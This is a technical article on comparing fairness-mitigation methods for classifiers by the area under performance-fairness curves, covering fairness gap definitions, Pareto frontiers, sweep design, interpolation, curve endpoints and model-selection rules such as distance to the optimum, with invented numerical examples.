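# Comparing Fair Classifiers by the Area Under the Performance-Fairness Curve

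## What is being traded: performance, group fairness and operating points

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into those likely or unlikely to end in repayment, or short biographies by the person's occupation. Classifiers trained on ordinary data often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Many bias-mitigation methods aim to narrow this difference, and most have an adjustable strength. A low strength leaves the classifier nearly unchanged, and increasing it narrows the difference between groups but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

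This makes it hard to say which of two methods is better, because each offers a range of classifiers and the answer may depend on which ones are compared. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that no approach performed best on every dataset. *FairSelect* (2026), a toolkit for testing methods singly and in combination, found that some combinations improved both fairness and predictive performance on a clinical task, while others had no effect or made things worse.

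The comparison needs two axes, performance and fairness. Performance here means overall accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, though another measure such as the F-score could replace it. Fairness is harder to measure because it has several competing definitions, and most of them produce many numbers where the comparison needs one.

### Three ways to measure a gap

The definitions below all belong to group fairness, which compares how a classifier behaves across groups that differ in a protected attribute such as gender or race. $Y$ is the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction, and $A$ is the person's group. An outcome of 1 is favourable (the applicant would repay).

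Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions in both groups. The corresponding fairness gap is

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2)|.$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender could pick carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, approve the same percentage of each, and pass. And where the groups really do differ in how often they repay, a classifier that made no mistakes at all would fail. They proposed conditioning on the true outcome instead. Equal opportunity looks only at people who deserve the favourable decision and compares their chances of getting it, that is, the true positive rate (TPR) of each group:

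$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2, Y=1)|.$$

Equalized odds is stricter. It also requires equal false positive rates, the rates at which undeserving people get the favourable decision. Hardt and colleagues stated these criteria as equalities, which a classifier either meets or misses. To measure the size of a miss, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, take the largest difference that occurs. With two groups and two outcomes, their equalized odds gap is

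$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2, Y=y)|.$$

Take an invented lender with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 54 of 60 (0.90) | 32 of 40 (0.80) | 0.10 |
| Approved, of those who would not | 14 of 40 (0.35) | 12 of 60 (0.20) | 0.15 |
| Approved, of all applicants | 68 of 100 (0.68) | 44 of 100 (0.44) | 0.24 |

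The classifier gets 160 of the 200 cases right, an accuracy of 0.80. Its equal opportunity gap is 0.10, its equalized odds gap 0.15 and its demographic parity gap 0.24. People often report a fairness score instead, 1 minus the gap, so that higher is better on both axes. The classifier's fairness scores are then 0.90, 0.85 and 0.76. A perfect classifier would score 1 on the first two but 0.80 on demographic parity, because 60 per cent of one group would repay and 40 per cent of the other.

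No gap of this kind can establish whether a classifier is fair in the everyday sense. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution, so every measure built from those quantities has the same value in both. The best predictor in the first uses group membership or a proxy for it, such as the language spoken at home, while the best predictor in the second uses only a feature directly relevant to repayment, such as wealth. Most people would judge the two differently. A fairness score measures one specific disparity, and a curve drawn from such scores has the same limit.

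### From many gaps to one score

With two groups and one favourable outcome, a single subtraction is enough to measure the gap between the groups. The dataset that researchers most often use to compare performance-fairness curves in language processing has 28 possible outcomes, each an occupation. It comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The classifier reads a biography without its opening sentence and predicts the person's occupation. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns reduced the differences in TPR between men and women but did not eliminate them, and the differences followed the existing gender balance of each occupation. The gender labels come from pronouns and are binary, a simplification that the paper acknowledges.

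Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, added a second attribute, economic status, based on whether the person's country is wealthy. In a manual check of just over 200 biographies, this label was 93 per cent accurate. They added economic status because a classifier can look fair between men and women, and between richer and poorer countries, while failing women from poorer countries. Crossing the two attributes gives four intersectional groups, so the resulting dataset, usually called BIOS, yields 28 × 4 = 112 true positive rates for every classifier.

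It is hard to judge fairness from a table that size. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) gives the rates for two classifiers with the same design and random seed that differed only in training time. For disc jockeys, the first classifier's rates were reasonably even across economic status but uneven across gender. The second's were uneven across both, but its overall TPR was higher. For paralegals, the second was more even but substantially worse at recognising paralegals from every group. Which classifier is fairer depends on how one combines the rates.

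Their framework does the adding up in two steps. Let $M_{c,g}$ be the TPR for class $c$ and group $g$. The first step combines the groups within each class into one number $\beta_c$, and the second combines the classes into one number $\delta$. Each step involves a decision. Within a class, one can work with the raw rates, with each group's absolute distance from the class average, or with its ratio to that average. Then one has to average the results or take an extreme, and most of the options in the literature are cases of the generalised mean

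$$\mathcal{M}_p(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. At $p=2$ it is the quadratic mean, which gives larger gaps more weight, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest gap.

Different ways of summarizing the gaps between groups can give quite different fairness scores for the same predictions. Suppose there are two classes and four groups of equal size, with TPRs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 in the first class and 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30 in the second. The average distance from the class mean is 0.05 in the first class and 0.15 in the second. Averaging these gives a gap of 0.10 and a fairness score of 0.90. Someone who cares about the worst case could instead use the largest difference between any two groups within a class, which is 0.40, and report a score of 0.60.

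The aggregation method can also change which classifier ranks as fairer. If one classifier has a gap of 0.10 in each of two classes and another has gaps of 0 and 0.16, the second is fairer by the ordinary average (0.08 against 0.10) but less fair by the quadratic mean (about 0.11 against 0.10).

For their own experiments on BIOS, Han and colleagues add up the gaps within each class without weighting the groups, and then take the quadratic mean over classes so that the less fair occupations count for more. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, had written the same recipe out as

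$$\text{fairness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{g}|TPR_{c,g} - TPR_c|\Big)^2},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $TPR_c$ is the rate for class $c$ over everyone. With two groups the inner sum equals the plain difference between them, so for a single class the formula agrees with the lender's 0.10. With four groups it runs larger. The two-class example above comes out at 0.55, and since nothing keeps a sum over four groups below 1, a very uneven classifier could even score below zero. A fairness score of 0.60 from this formula and one of 0.60 from a simple average are different findings.

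The recipe also gives every occupation the same weight, however few people it includes. Only about 30 per cent of the biographies have both labels. That leaves 221 rappers in the training data, of whom about 1 per cent, or two or three people, are women from less wealthy countries.

These choices are made before any curve is drawn. Two teams could train identical classifiers, aggregate the results differently and get curves of different shapes, and the areas under those curves couldn't be used to tell which team had made the more sensible choice. Han and colleagues say the choice should depend on its purpose, with raw rates, especially the lowest, used when the concern is the worst-served group, and gaps or ratios used when it is inequality between groups. They also suggest publishing the full table of predicted against true classes for each group, from which readers can compute any other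 metric they prefer. For BIOS, this takes only about 3,000 numbers.

### Settings, operating points and the frontier

With both axes fixed, a trained classifier at a given setting has an operating point, the pair of numbers that measure its performance and fairness. The trade-off setting is what one varies to move between operating points. It differs depending on whether the method acts before, during or after training. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) use these three categories to sort the 14 methods in *fairlib*, a software toolkit.

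Before training, a method can rebalance the data, and the setting is how far to move the mix of groups towards balance. During training, a method can add a penalty to the training loss, and the setting is the penalty's weight. After training, a method can adjust the classifier's outputs. For instance, *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shifts a top share of the disadvantaged group's risk scores towards the other group's distribution, and the setting is the size of that share.

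The four methods that Han and colleagues compared on BIOS, each of which came out best under at least one rule for picking a model, are of the second and third kinds:

- INLP (iterative null-space projection), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), *Null It Out*, takes a trained network's internal representation of a text, trains a simple linear classifier to guess the protected attribute from it, removes the directions which that classifier relied on, and repeats; the setting is the number of rounds.
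- ADV (adversarial training), from Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the protected attribute while the main network learns a representation that defeats it; the setting is the weight $\lambda$ on the discriminator's part of the objective.
- DADV, from Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, uses several discriminators and pushes them to pick up different traces of the attribute, which adds a second weight to tune.
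- A-ADV, from the 2022 paper by Han and colleagues whose formula appears above, also gives the discriminator the true class, so that the main network has to hide the attribute within each occupation, which is closer to what equal opportunity asks for.

Two invented methods, A and B, illustrate the results of sweeping the setting. Both start from the same untreated classifier at setting 0, as methods in *fairlib* do. Fairness is measured by the equal opportunity score. The lender's classifier from earlier is method A at setting 2.

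| Setting | A: accuracy | A: fairness | B: accuracy | B: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both performance and fairness and better on at least one. Method A at setting 2 dominates method A at setting 3, since it is both more accurate and fairer. Method B at setting 2 also dominates method B at setting 3, although the two tie on fairness. Someone who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to use a dominated classifier. The points that no other available point dominates form the Pareto frontier. Each method here has four of its five points on its frontier, and joining them gives its performance-fairness curve (PFC), whose area the scores in this field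 measure.

Dominated points occur in practice because a stronger setting does not always increase fairness. With adversarial training on a dataset of tweets, Han and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to about 1 and saw the gaps between groups narrow while accuracy rose for both groups. From about 16 upwards, the classifier became more biased again. The word "trade-off" is therefore accurate for the frontier, where by definition one can gain on one axis only by giving something up on the other, but not for every change of setting.

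A classifier from one method can also dominate a classifier from another. At setting 1, A dominates B. At setting 4, B dominates A. At setting 2 neither dominates, because A is more accurate by two points and B is fairer by two. The two methods are therefore hard to rank, since A has the better classifiers at the accurate end of the range and B has the better ones at the fair end.

### How the sweep differs from a ROC curve

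The performance-fairness curve is produced differently from the more familiar ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For an ROC curve, one trained model gives each case a score, and only the decision threshold changes, for example from approving everyone above 0.9 to approving everyone above 0.8. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve always runs from the corner where the model approves nobody to the corner where it approves everybody. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

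Varying the trade-off setting changes the classifier itself, often through retraining. The resulting curve has fairness on one axis and no guaranteed end points, and the area under it is not a probability.

Some fairness measures use areas from ROC curves. One is ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area), the area between the separate ROC curves of two groups (*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, 2025). It shows whether one model separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups across all thresholds. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) reports that chance alone can inflate ABROCA in small or unbalanced samples. An ABROCA of zero also does not guarantee equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues showed that two groups can have the same ROC curve while a given threshold falls at different points along it, so a single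 cut-off still gives the groups different error rates.

The xAUC of Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, measures how often a positive case from one group scores above a negative case from the other. They trained a model on data about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with AUCs of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white ones. But the probability that it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently was 0.604, compared with 0.813 when the groups were reversed. Both measures describe a single scoring model. Either could serve as the fairness axis of a performance-fairness curve, and Liu and colleagues use the xAUC difference this way, but neither shows which of two mitigation methods offers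 the better range of classifiers.

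## Building the curve from trained models

To build a performance-fairness curve, one trains a method at many settings, repeats each run with different random seeds, and measures accuracy and fairness. One then removes the dominated points, joins the rest, and fixes the curve's two ends. Each step involves a choice, and some choices raise one method's curve more than another's.

From here on, A and B are two new hypothetical methods, which replace the pair in the earlier table. Their task has several classes, and the largest holds 30 per cent of the cases. After a full sweep, each method has five operating points on its frontier.

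| Fairness score | A: accuracy | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The second models give the (fairness score, accuracy) points (0.70, 0.80) for A and (0.70, 0.78) for B. The two methods would rarely produce the same fairness scores in a real sweep, but using the same scores here keeps the arithmetic short.

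### Sweeping the setting

The sweep should run from no mitigation to a strength at which the classifier barely works, and the spacing between settings matters too. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, warn that evenly spaced penalty weights often produce clumps of similar classifiers with long gaps between them, so they space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the paper that introduced A-ADV, Han and colleagues also draw the discriminator's weight from a logarithmic range, between 0.001 and 1,000. Xian and colleagues test Reductions, whose setting is the size of the gap it tolerates, at 16 values from 100 down to 0.001, each about half the one before. For INLP, where the setting is a number of rounds, one can measure the classifier after every round.

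Each method should also get a similar budget. Adding a classifier to the pool can push the frontier outwards but never inwards, so a method tried at 100 settings has an advantage over one tried at ten. This is a particular problem with methods like DADV, which has two weights to tune and therefore many more combinations. One can equalise either the number of training runs or the computing time, though equal computing time lets faster methods try more settings. The search can take a lot of computing time. For their experiments on BIOS, Han and colleagues trained 162 combinations of settings with five seeds each, which took about 466 hours on graphics processors.

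Even a very fine grid can miss part of the frontier. Most methods that act during training minimise a sum of the form

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}.$$

Suppose B worked this way, with the true error rate and the true gap in the sum. For its second model to beat its first, a gain of 0.10 in fairness has to outweigh a loss of 0.04 in accuracy, which requires $\lambda$ to be at least 0.4. For the second model to beat the third, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.3. No value satisfies both, so the sweep would never find B's second model, even though none of B's other models dominates it. Wei and Niethammer point out that weighted sums miss such models wherever the frontier curves inward.

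They propose a different objective, Chebyshev scalarisation. It takes the shortfall from the best attainable value on each axis, weights the two shortfalls, and minimises whichever is larger. B's first three models fall short of the best accuracy by 0, 0.04 and 0.07, and of perfect fairness by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. With a weight of 7 on accuracy and 1 on fairness, the larger weighted shortfalls are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.49, so the objective selects the second model. Actual training uses smooth stand-ins for accuracy and the gap, so a dent in the training objectives may not appear at the same place in the measured curve.

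### Repeating over seeds

Training the same method twice at the same setting usually gives two different classifiers, because the network starts from random weights and sees the data in random order. The differences can be large. When Han and colleagues picked the fairest ADV models on BIOS for *Fair Enough*, the models' accuracy averaged 51.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points.

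One way to combine the runs is to average accuracy and fairness at each setting and draw a single frontier through the averages, as the A-ADV paper does with five seeds. The curve is smooth, but when runs vary as much as ADV's, the average may not resemble any of the trained classifiers. Wei and Niethammer instead pool the classifiers from several random splits of the data and draw one frontier around them. This takes into account every classifier the search found, but it also rewards luck, since the frontier moves outwards as the pool grows.

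Xian and colleagues build a separate frontier for each of five seeds, score each frontier and average the scores. This approach is best for comparing methods because a team could have got each frontier from a single sweep, and the five scores show how much the result varies between sweeps.

### Removing dominated points

Every measured accuracy or gap is an estimate from a finite sample, so the best of many estimates tends to be better than the true value. Suppose ten classifiers have the same fairness and the same true accuracy of 0.80. On a test set of 1,000 cases, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.013. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the highest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 0.82 on average.

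One should remove dominated points using validation data and use the test data only to measure the classifiers that remain. Suppose a classifier's true score is 0.80, but it scores about 0.82 by chance on the data used to remove dominated points, and so is kept. If those are the test data, its reported score will be 0.82, whereas measuring it again on fresh test data would give about 0.80.

Xian and colleagues follow this order for each seed, keeping the classifiers that are Pareto-optimal on the validation data and calculating the score from their test results. Wei and Niethammer instead measure every candidate on test data and keep those that no other candidate dominates there. They aim to give a regulator or another interested party a range of classifiers to choose from, and their procedure needs no third portion of data, which helps when data are scarce. But it is a poor basis for comparing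 methods, because the upward bias is larger for a method with more candidates or noisier results.

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in culling on test data. It overstates what a user will get, because the user must choose using only validation results and may pick a classifier that the culling would remove. It also lets a method score well by returning as many models as possible, since the culling then removes the poor ones.

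A model selected on validation data may dominate another selected model on the test data. Han and colleagues found this when they combined A-ADV with DADV on a dataset of tweets. They chose the fairest model on validation data that lost no more than 5 per cent of accuracy, then repeated the choice with a limit of 10 per cent. On the test data, the model chosen under the looser limit had an accuracy of 64.2 per cent and a fairness of 95.7, against 72.4 and 95.9 under the stricter limit, although the looser limit should have given a fairer model.

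More data would make such reversals rarer, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a frontier found on a sample can approximate all the truly optimal trade-offs but may include other points that are close to optimal on only some objectives.

Feurer and colleagues deal with the reversals by drawing two fronts from the survivors. The optimistic front contains those that no other survivor dominates on the test data, and the pessimistic front contains those that dominate no other survivor. In one experiment, they tuned a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, for both precision and recall on a credit dataset of 1,000 cases. They measured each front by the area it dominates.

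| Area dominated | After 200 settings | After 500 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Validation front | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Test, optimistic | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Test, pessimistic | 0.606 | 0.572 |

The longer search improved the validation result, as a longer search always must, but an unlucky user could have ended up worse off than after the shorter search.

Before calculating the area, Xian and colleagues remove any validation survivors that other survivors dominate on the test data, so their score describes the optimistic front. This biases the score upwards, but the bias should be much smaller than from culling every candidate on test data, because only the validation survivors are eligible. A cautious comparison would also report the pessimistic front.

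### Joining the points

The simplest way to join the surviving points is with a staircase. Its height at each required level of fairness is the accuracy of the most accurate classifier that is at least that fair. For method A at a required fairness of 0.75, the staircase gives 0.74, the accuracy of A's third model. A straight line between A's second and third models gives 0.77 there.

The staircase includes only trained classifiers, but it lowers a method's score when the sweep is sparse, because each missing setting makes a step wider. With straight lines, the score depends less on the number of settings, but it includes operating points that nobody has trained. Including these points is justified if each decision may be made by choosing at random between the two classifiers that a line connects.

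Take two classifiers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. For each new case, toss a weighted coin that ignores everything about the case, and use $h_1$ with probability $w$ and $h_2$ otherwise. The chance that the mixture is right is

$$w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_2,$$

which is exactly the interpolated accuracy. The true positive rate of each group averages in the same way. Let $d_1$ be the rate for group 1 minus the rate for group 2 under $h_1$, with its sign kept, and $d_2$ the same difference under $h_2$. The difference under the mixture is then $w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2$, and by the triangle inequality

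$$|w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2| \;\le\; w\,|d_1| + (1-w)\,|d_2|.$$

The left side is the mixture's gap and the right side is the interpolated gap, so the mixture is at least as fair as the corresponding point on the straight line. The two sides are equal when both classifiers favour the same group. When they favour different groups, the gaps partly or completely cancel. For example, an even mixture of a classifier that favours group 1 by 0.10 and one that favours group 2 by 0.10 has no gap.

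The argument also applies to the equalized odds gap, because the inequality holds for each difference and therefore for the largest one. It applies to the BIOS formula too, because sums of absolute values and quadratic means both satisfy the triangle inequality.

The proof fails when fairness is measured as a ratio. Suppose one classifier has true positive rates of 0.45 and 0.90 in the two groups, and another has 0.10 in both. Their ratios are 0.5 and 1, so interpolation gives 0.75 for an even mixture of the two. But the mixture has rates of 0.275 and 0.50, a ratio of 0.55. The accuracy part of the proof also fails if performance is measured by an F-score, because an F-score is not an average over cases.

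A mixture can perform better than one of a method's own models. An even mixture of B's first and third models has a fairness of at least (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70 and an accuracy of (0.82 + 0.75)/2 = 0.785. B's second model also has a fairness of 0.70, but its accuracy is only 0.78. The mixture beats it because it lies below the line between its neighbours, which is also why no penalty weight could find it. If random decisions are allowed, the best curve for B skips the second model, so the weighted sum's failure to find it does no harm here. Xian and colleagues join neighbouring frontier points without skipping any, which in this example lowers B's curve by at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

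Some methods already randomise, such as Reductions, which returns a set of classifiers and a probability of using each. But randomising is hard to defend in some settings. A lender could give different answers to two applicants with identical files, and could offer no reason for the difference except chance. A rejected applicant could also reapply until they were accepted. The lender could prevent this by fixing each person's random draw in advance, but identical applicants could still get different answers.

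Wei and Niethammer similarly object that a completely random classifier is fair by almost every measure, yet people would be reluctant to accept it, partly because it is arbitrary. For decisions about loans, jobs or bail, where people can expect consistent treatment and an explanation, the staircase is the safer choice. Straight lines are reasonable for a low-stakes task such as sorting articles by topic. All the methods in a comparison need the same kind of join.

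### Where the curve ends

The unmitigated model, the classifier at setting 0, is at the accurate end of the curve, so A and B both start at (0.60, 0.82). This model also meets any lower fairness requirement, so the curve is flat at lower levels of fairness.

In practice, the methods' starting points differ a little. When Han and colleagues picked the most accurate model for each of their four methods on BIOS, test accuracy ranged only from 81.3 to 81.5 per cent, but fairness ranged from 58.6 for A-ADV to 62.4 for INLP. Training one unmitigated model per seed and using it as every method's starting point would remove these differences.

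At the fair end is a constant classifier, which gives the same answer in every case. Its true positive rate is 1 for every group in the class it always predicts and 0 for every group in the other classes, so all the gaps are zero. Its accuracy is the share of the largest class, which is 0.30 in the example. (A fairness score based on the lowest raw rate would treat it very differently, since that rate is 0.)

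Strong mitigation can move a trained model to nearly the same point. In *Fair Enough*, INLP's fairest model had a test fairness of 100 and an accuracy of 29.8 per cent, close to the 29.9 per cent share of the training data made up by professors, the largest class. The model probably labelled almost everyone a professor, although its fairness on the validation data was only 86.6.

Xian and colleagues add the constant classifier to every curve. It requires no training, so every method can use it, and all the curves then cover the same range of fairness. The drawback is that the fairest part of a curve may consist mostly of mixtures with a useless classifier. If a method's fairest trained model had a fairness of 0.80, the whole line from there to 1.00 would come from giving the constant answer to a growing share of the cases. The alternative is to stop each curve at its last trained point and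 compare only the range that all the methods reach.

The two ends also provide a baseline. Xian and colleagues draw a straight line from the unmitigated model to the constant classifier to show how much fairness one can gain without a mitigation method. In the example, the line has an accuracy of 0.56 at a fairness of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for A and 0.75 for B. A method below this line would be worse than choosing randomly between the unmitigated model and the constant classifier.

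### Training one network for every setting

Most of the computation needed to build a curve goes into training a separate model for each setting. These models solve closely related problems and could share much of what they learn, as Google Research's *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* notes. In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed training one network that takes the setting as an extra input. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) adapted the idea to fairness in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*.

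During training, their procedure repeatedly draws a penalty weight $\lambda$ at random and feeds it to the network along with the data. Extra layers use $\lambda$ to rescale and shift the network's internal features, so the same network can behave differently at different weights. Training minimises the average loss over all the weights drawn:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[\,\text{prediction loss}(\lambda) + \lambda \times \text{fairness loss}(\lambda)\,\big].$$

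Afterwards, one enters any $\lambda$ and measures the classifier that results. A sweep of 40 or even 400 settings then requires only repeated evaluation.

Taufiq and colleagues report that the single network took about 105 minutes to train, while 40 separate models took about 100 minutes each, or roughly 67 hours in total. In theory, the single network matches the separate models if it is large enough, but it is hard to check whether it is. To test for a match, they trained two separate models at random settings for each of 12 curves, on tabular, image and text data. They detected a shortfall in the single network on only two curves, both for Adult, a dataset about predicting income. They also put confidence intervals around the curve.

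Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, store the range of trade-offs in the network's weights instead. They train two complete sets of weights, $\omega_1$ for accuracy and $\omega_2$ for fairness, and use the blend

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\omega_1 + \alpha\,\omega_2.$$

For each batch of training data, the method draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1 and applies the fairness penalty with strength $\alpha$, so that every blend along the line learns its own trade-off. A further penalty keeps the two sets of weights from becoming alike. The method needs twice the memory of a single fixed model and took 36 per cent longer to train, averaged over four tabular datasets. Its frontier coincided with that of 20 separately trained models in most of the comparisons.

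Blending weights, unlike choosing between classifiers at random, produces a single classifier that always gives the same answer to the same case. This avoids the objection to random decisions, but the mixture proof doesn't apply to a blend, so one has to measure its accuracy and fairness like those of any other model.

Neither shortcut can replace the sweep for every method, because both need a penalty whose strength can vary smoothly during training. INLP, for example, uses rounds of projection instead. Points from one network also share a single seed, so a smooth curve does not show that the results are reliable, and the whole training run still has to be repeated with different seeds. However, five repeats of Taufiq and colleagues' network would take about nine hours, compared with two weeks for five full sweeps.

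Even one training run of a very large model may be too expensive. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) considers people who bring discrimination claims in American courts and have to show that an employer could have used a less discriminatory model that performed comparably. Few of them could afford to train one such model, let alone enough to trace a frontier. The paper derives a formula for the frontier that a claimant can fit to as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the size of the contested one. So far the formula covers only demographic parity and one type of prediction loss, and the experiments use synthetic data. The formula estimates the best trade-off available to any model of a given size, so a claimant can use it to measure how far a model falls short of that trade-off, but not to tell which of two mitigation methods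 has the better curve.

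## Why the choice of one model per method can decide the winner

Most comparisons of mitigation methods use a table with one operating point per method instead of whole curves. For methods A and B, the choice of points determines which method wins, because A has the more accurate model at a fairness of 0.70, while B has the more accurate model at 0.80 and 0.90.

### The rules in use

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues sort the selection rules of earlier work into five kinds. Some papers take the model with the lowest validation loss, and some take the one with the highest accuracy or F-score. Others choose a point on the plotted curve by eye. Constrained selection takes the fairest model within a permitted drop in performance, or the best-performing model that reaches a required level of fairness. The fifth kind takes the model nearest to the utopia point, the corner of the plot where performance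 and fairness both have their best values.

Selecting a model by loss or accuracy ignores fairness and tends to pick one close to the unmitigated model. Adding the fairness penalty to the loss does not fix this. The lowest achievable value of error + $\lambda$ × unfairness never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so comparing totals across settings favours the weakest penalty.

Applied to A and B, the rules give these results:

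| Rule | A's model (fairness, accuracy) | B's model (fairness, accuracy) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | (0.60, 0.82) | (0.60, 0.82) | tie |
| Highest fairness | (1.00, 0.30) | (1.00, 0.30) | tie |
| Fairest, losing at most 5 points of accuracy | (0.70, 0.80) | (0.70, 0.78) | A |
| Fairest, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | (0.80, 0.74) | (0.80, 0.75) | B |
| Most accurate, gaining at least 10 points of fairness | (0.70, 0.80) | (0.70, 0.78) | A |
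| Most accurate, gaining at least 20 points of fairness | (0.80, 0.74) | (0.80, 0.75) | B |

The methods are the same in every row. With a permitted loss of 5 points, A's selected model dominates B's, but with 10 points the result reverses. At 7 points, the rule selects (0.70, 0.80) for A and (0.80, 0.75) for B, and neither dominates.

Real curves can behave the same way. Han, Shen and colleagues compare INLP on BIOS with FairSCL, a method based on contrastive learning. Among models with an accuracy of at least 0.70, INLP reaches a fairness of about 0.95 and FairSCL about 0.89. Among models with a fairness of at least 0.96, FairSCL reaches an accuracy of about 0.53 and INLP about 0.49. If a paper reported only one of these comparisons, its choice would decide which method appeared to be the clear winner.

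### Distance to the optimum

Constrained selection needs a limit, and someone has to choose it. Distance to the optimum (DTO) avoids the limit by combining the two axes into one number. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, borrowed it from the study of optimisation with several objectives. For a model with fairness $f$ and accuracy $a$, and a utopia point $(f^*, a^*)$,

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(f^* - f)^2 + (a^* - a)^2}.$$

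A smaller DTO is better. If one model dominates another, its shortfall from the utopia point is no larger on either axis and smaller on at least one, so the sum of its squared shortfalls is smaller, and so is its DTO. The model with the smallest DTO in any pool is therefore on the Pareto frontier.

The argument assumes that no model beats the utopia point on either axis. This assumption can fail if one sets the point using validation data and then measures distances on test data. If $a^*$ is 0.82, a model with a test accuracy of 0.84 is as far from the utopia point as an equally fair model with 0.80.

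The converse does not hold, since a smaller DTO does not imply dominance. Measured from (1, 1), the distances for A and B are:

| Fairness score | A: DTO | B: DTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| 0.70 | 0.361 | 0.372 |
| 0.80 | 0.328 | 0.320 |
| 0.90 | 0.412 | 0.354 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Both methods have their smallest DTO at a fairness of 0.80, where B wins by 0.320 to 0.328. This comparison uses only one model per method, so the rest of the curve doesn't affect the result. If A's accuracy at a fairness of 0.90 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, A would be a better method for anyone who needs that much fairness, but its smallest DTO would still be 0.328.

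DTO also needs a utopia point, and authors place it differently. Some use (1, 1). Others use the best values that any model reached, reasoning that no method could do better. In the example, the second choice lowers the point's accuracy to 0.82, the accuracy of the unmitigated model. A's selected model is still (0.80, 0.74), now with a DTO of 0.215. B's selected model changes from (0.80, 0.75) to (0.90, 0.66), with a DTO of 0.189. B still wins, but its selected model is 9 points less accurate and 10 points fairer than before.

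This happens because DTO sets an exchange rate between accuracy and fairness. Squaring makes a large shortfall count for more than a small one, so near any model, a point of accuracy is worth the accuracy shortfall divided by the fairness shortfall, in points of fairness. B's model at (0.80, 0.75) falls short of (1, 1) by 0.20 in fairness and 0.25 in accuracy, so a point of accuracy is worth 1.25 points of fairness. If the utopia point's accuracy drops to 0.82, the accuracy shortfall is 0.07 and a point of accuracy is worth 0.35 points of fairness, so giving up accuracy for fairness is more likely to improve DTO. Han and colleagues prove that the same effect holds when the utopia point's performance rises: of two models equally far from the original point, the one that performs better is then closer.

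Moving the point from which DTO is measured can also reverse a ranking. *Balancing out Bias* reports the same untreated BIOS classifier in two tables, with an accuracy of 82.3 per cent and a gap of 16.0 points in both, but its DTO is 0.093 in the first and 0.110 in the second. Both tables divide each score by the best value before taking the distance. The distances in the first table are consistent with a smallest gap of 7.4 points, and those in the second with a smallest gap of about 5.6 points.

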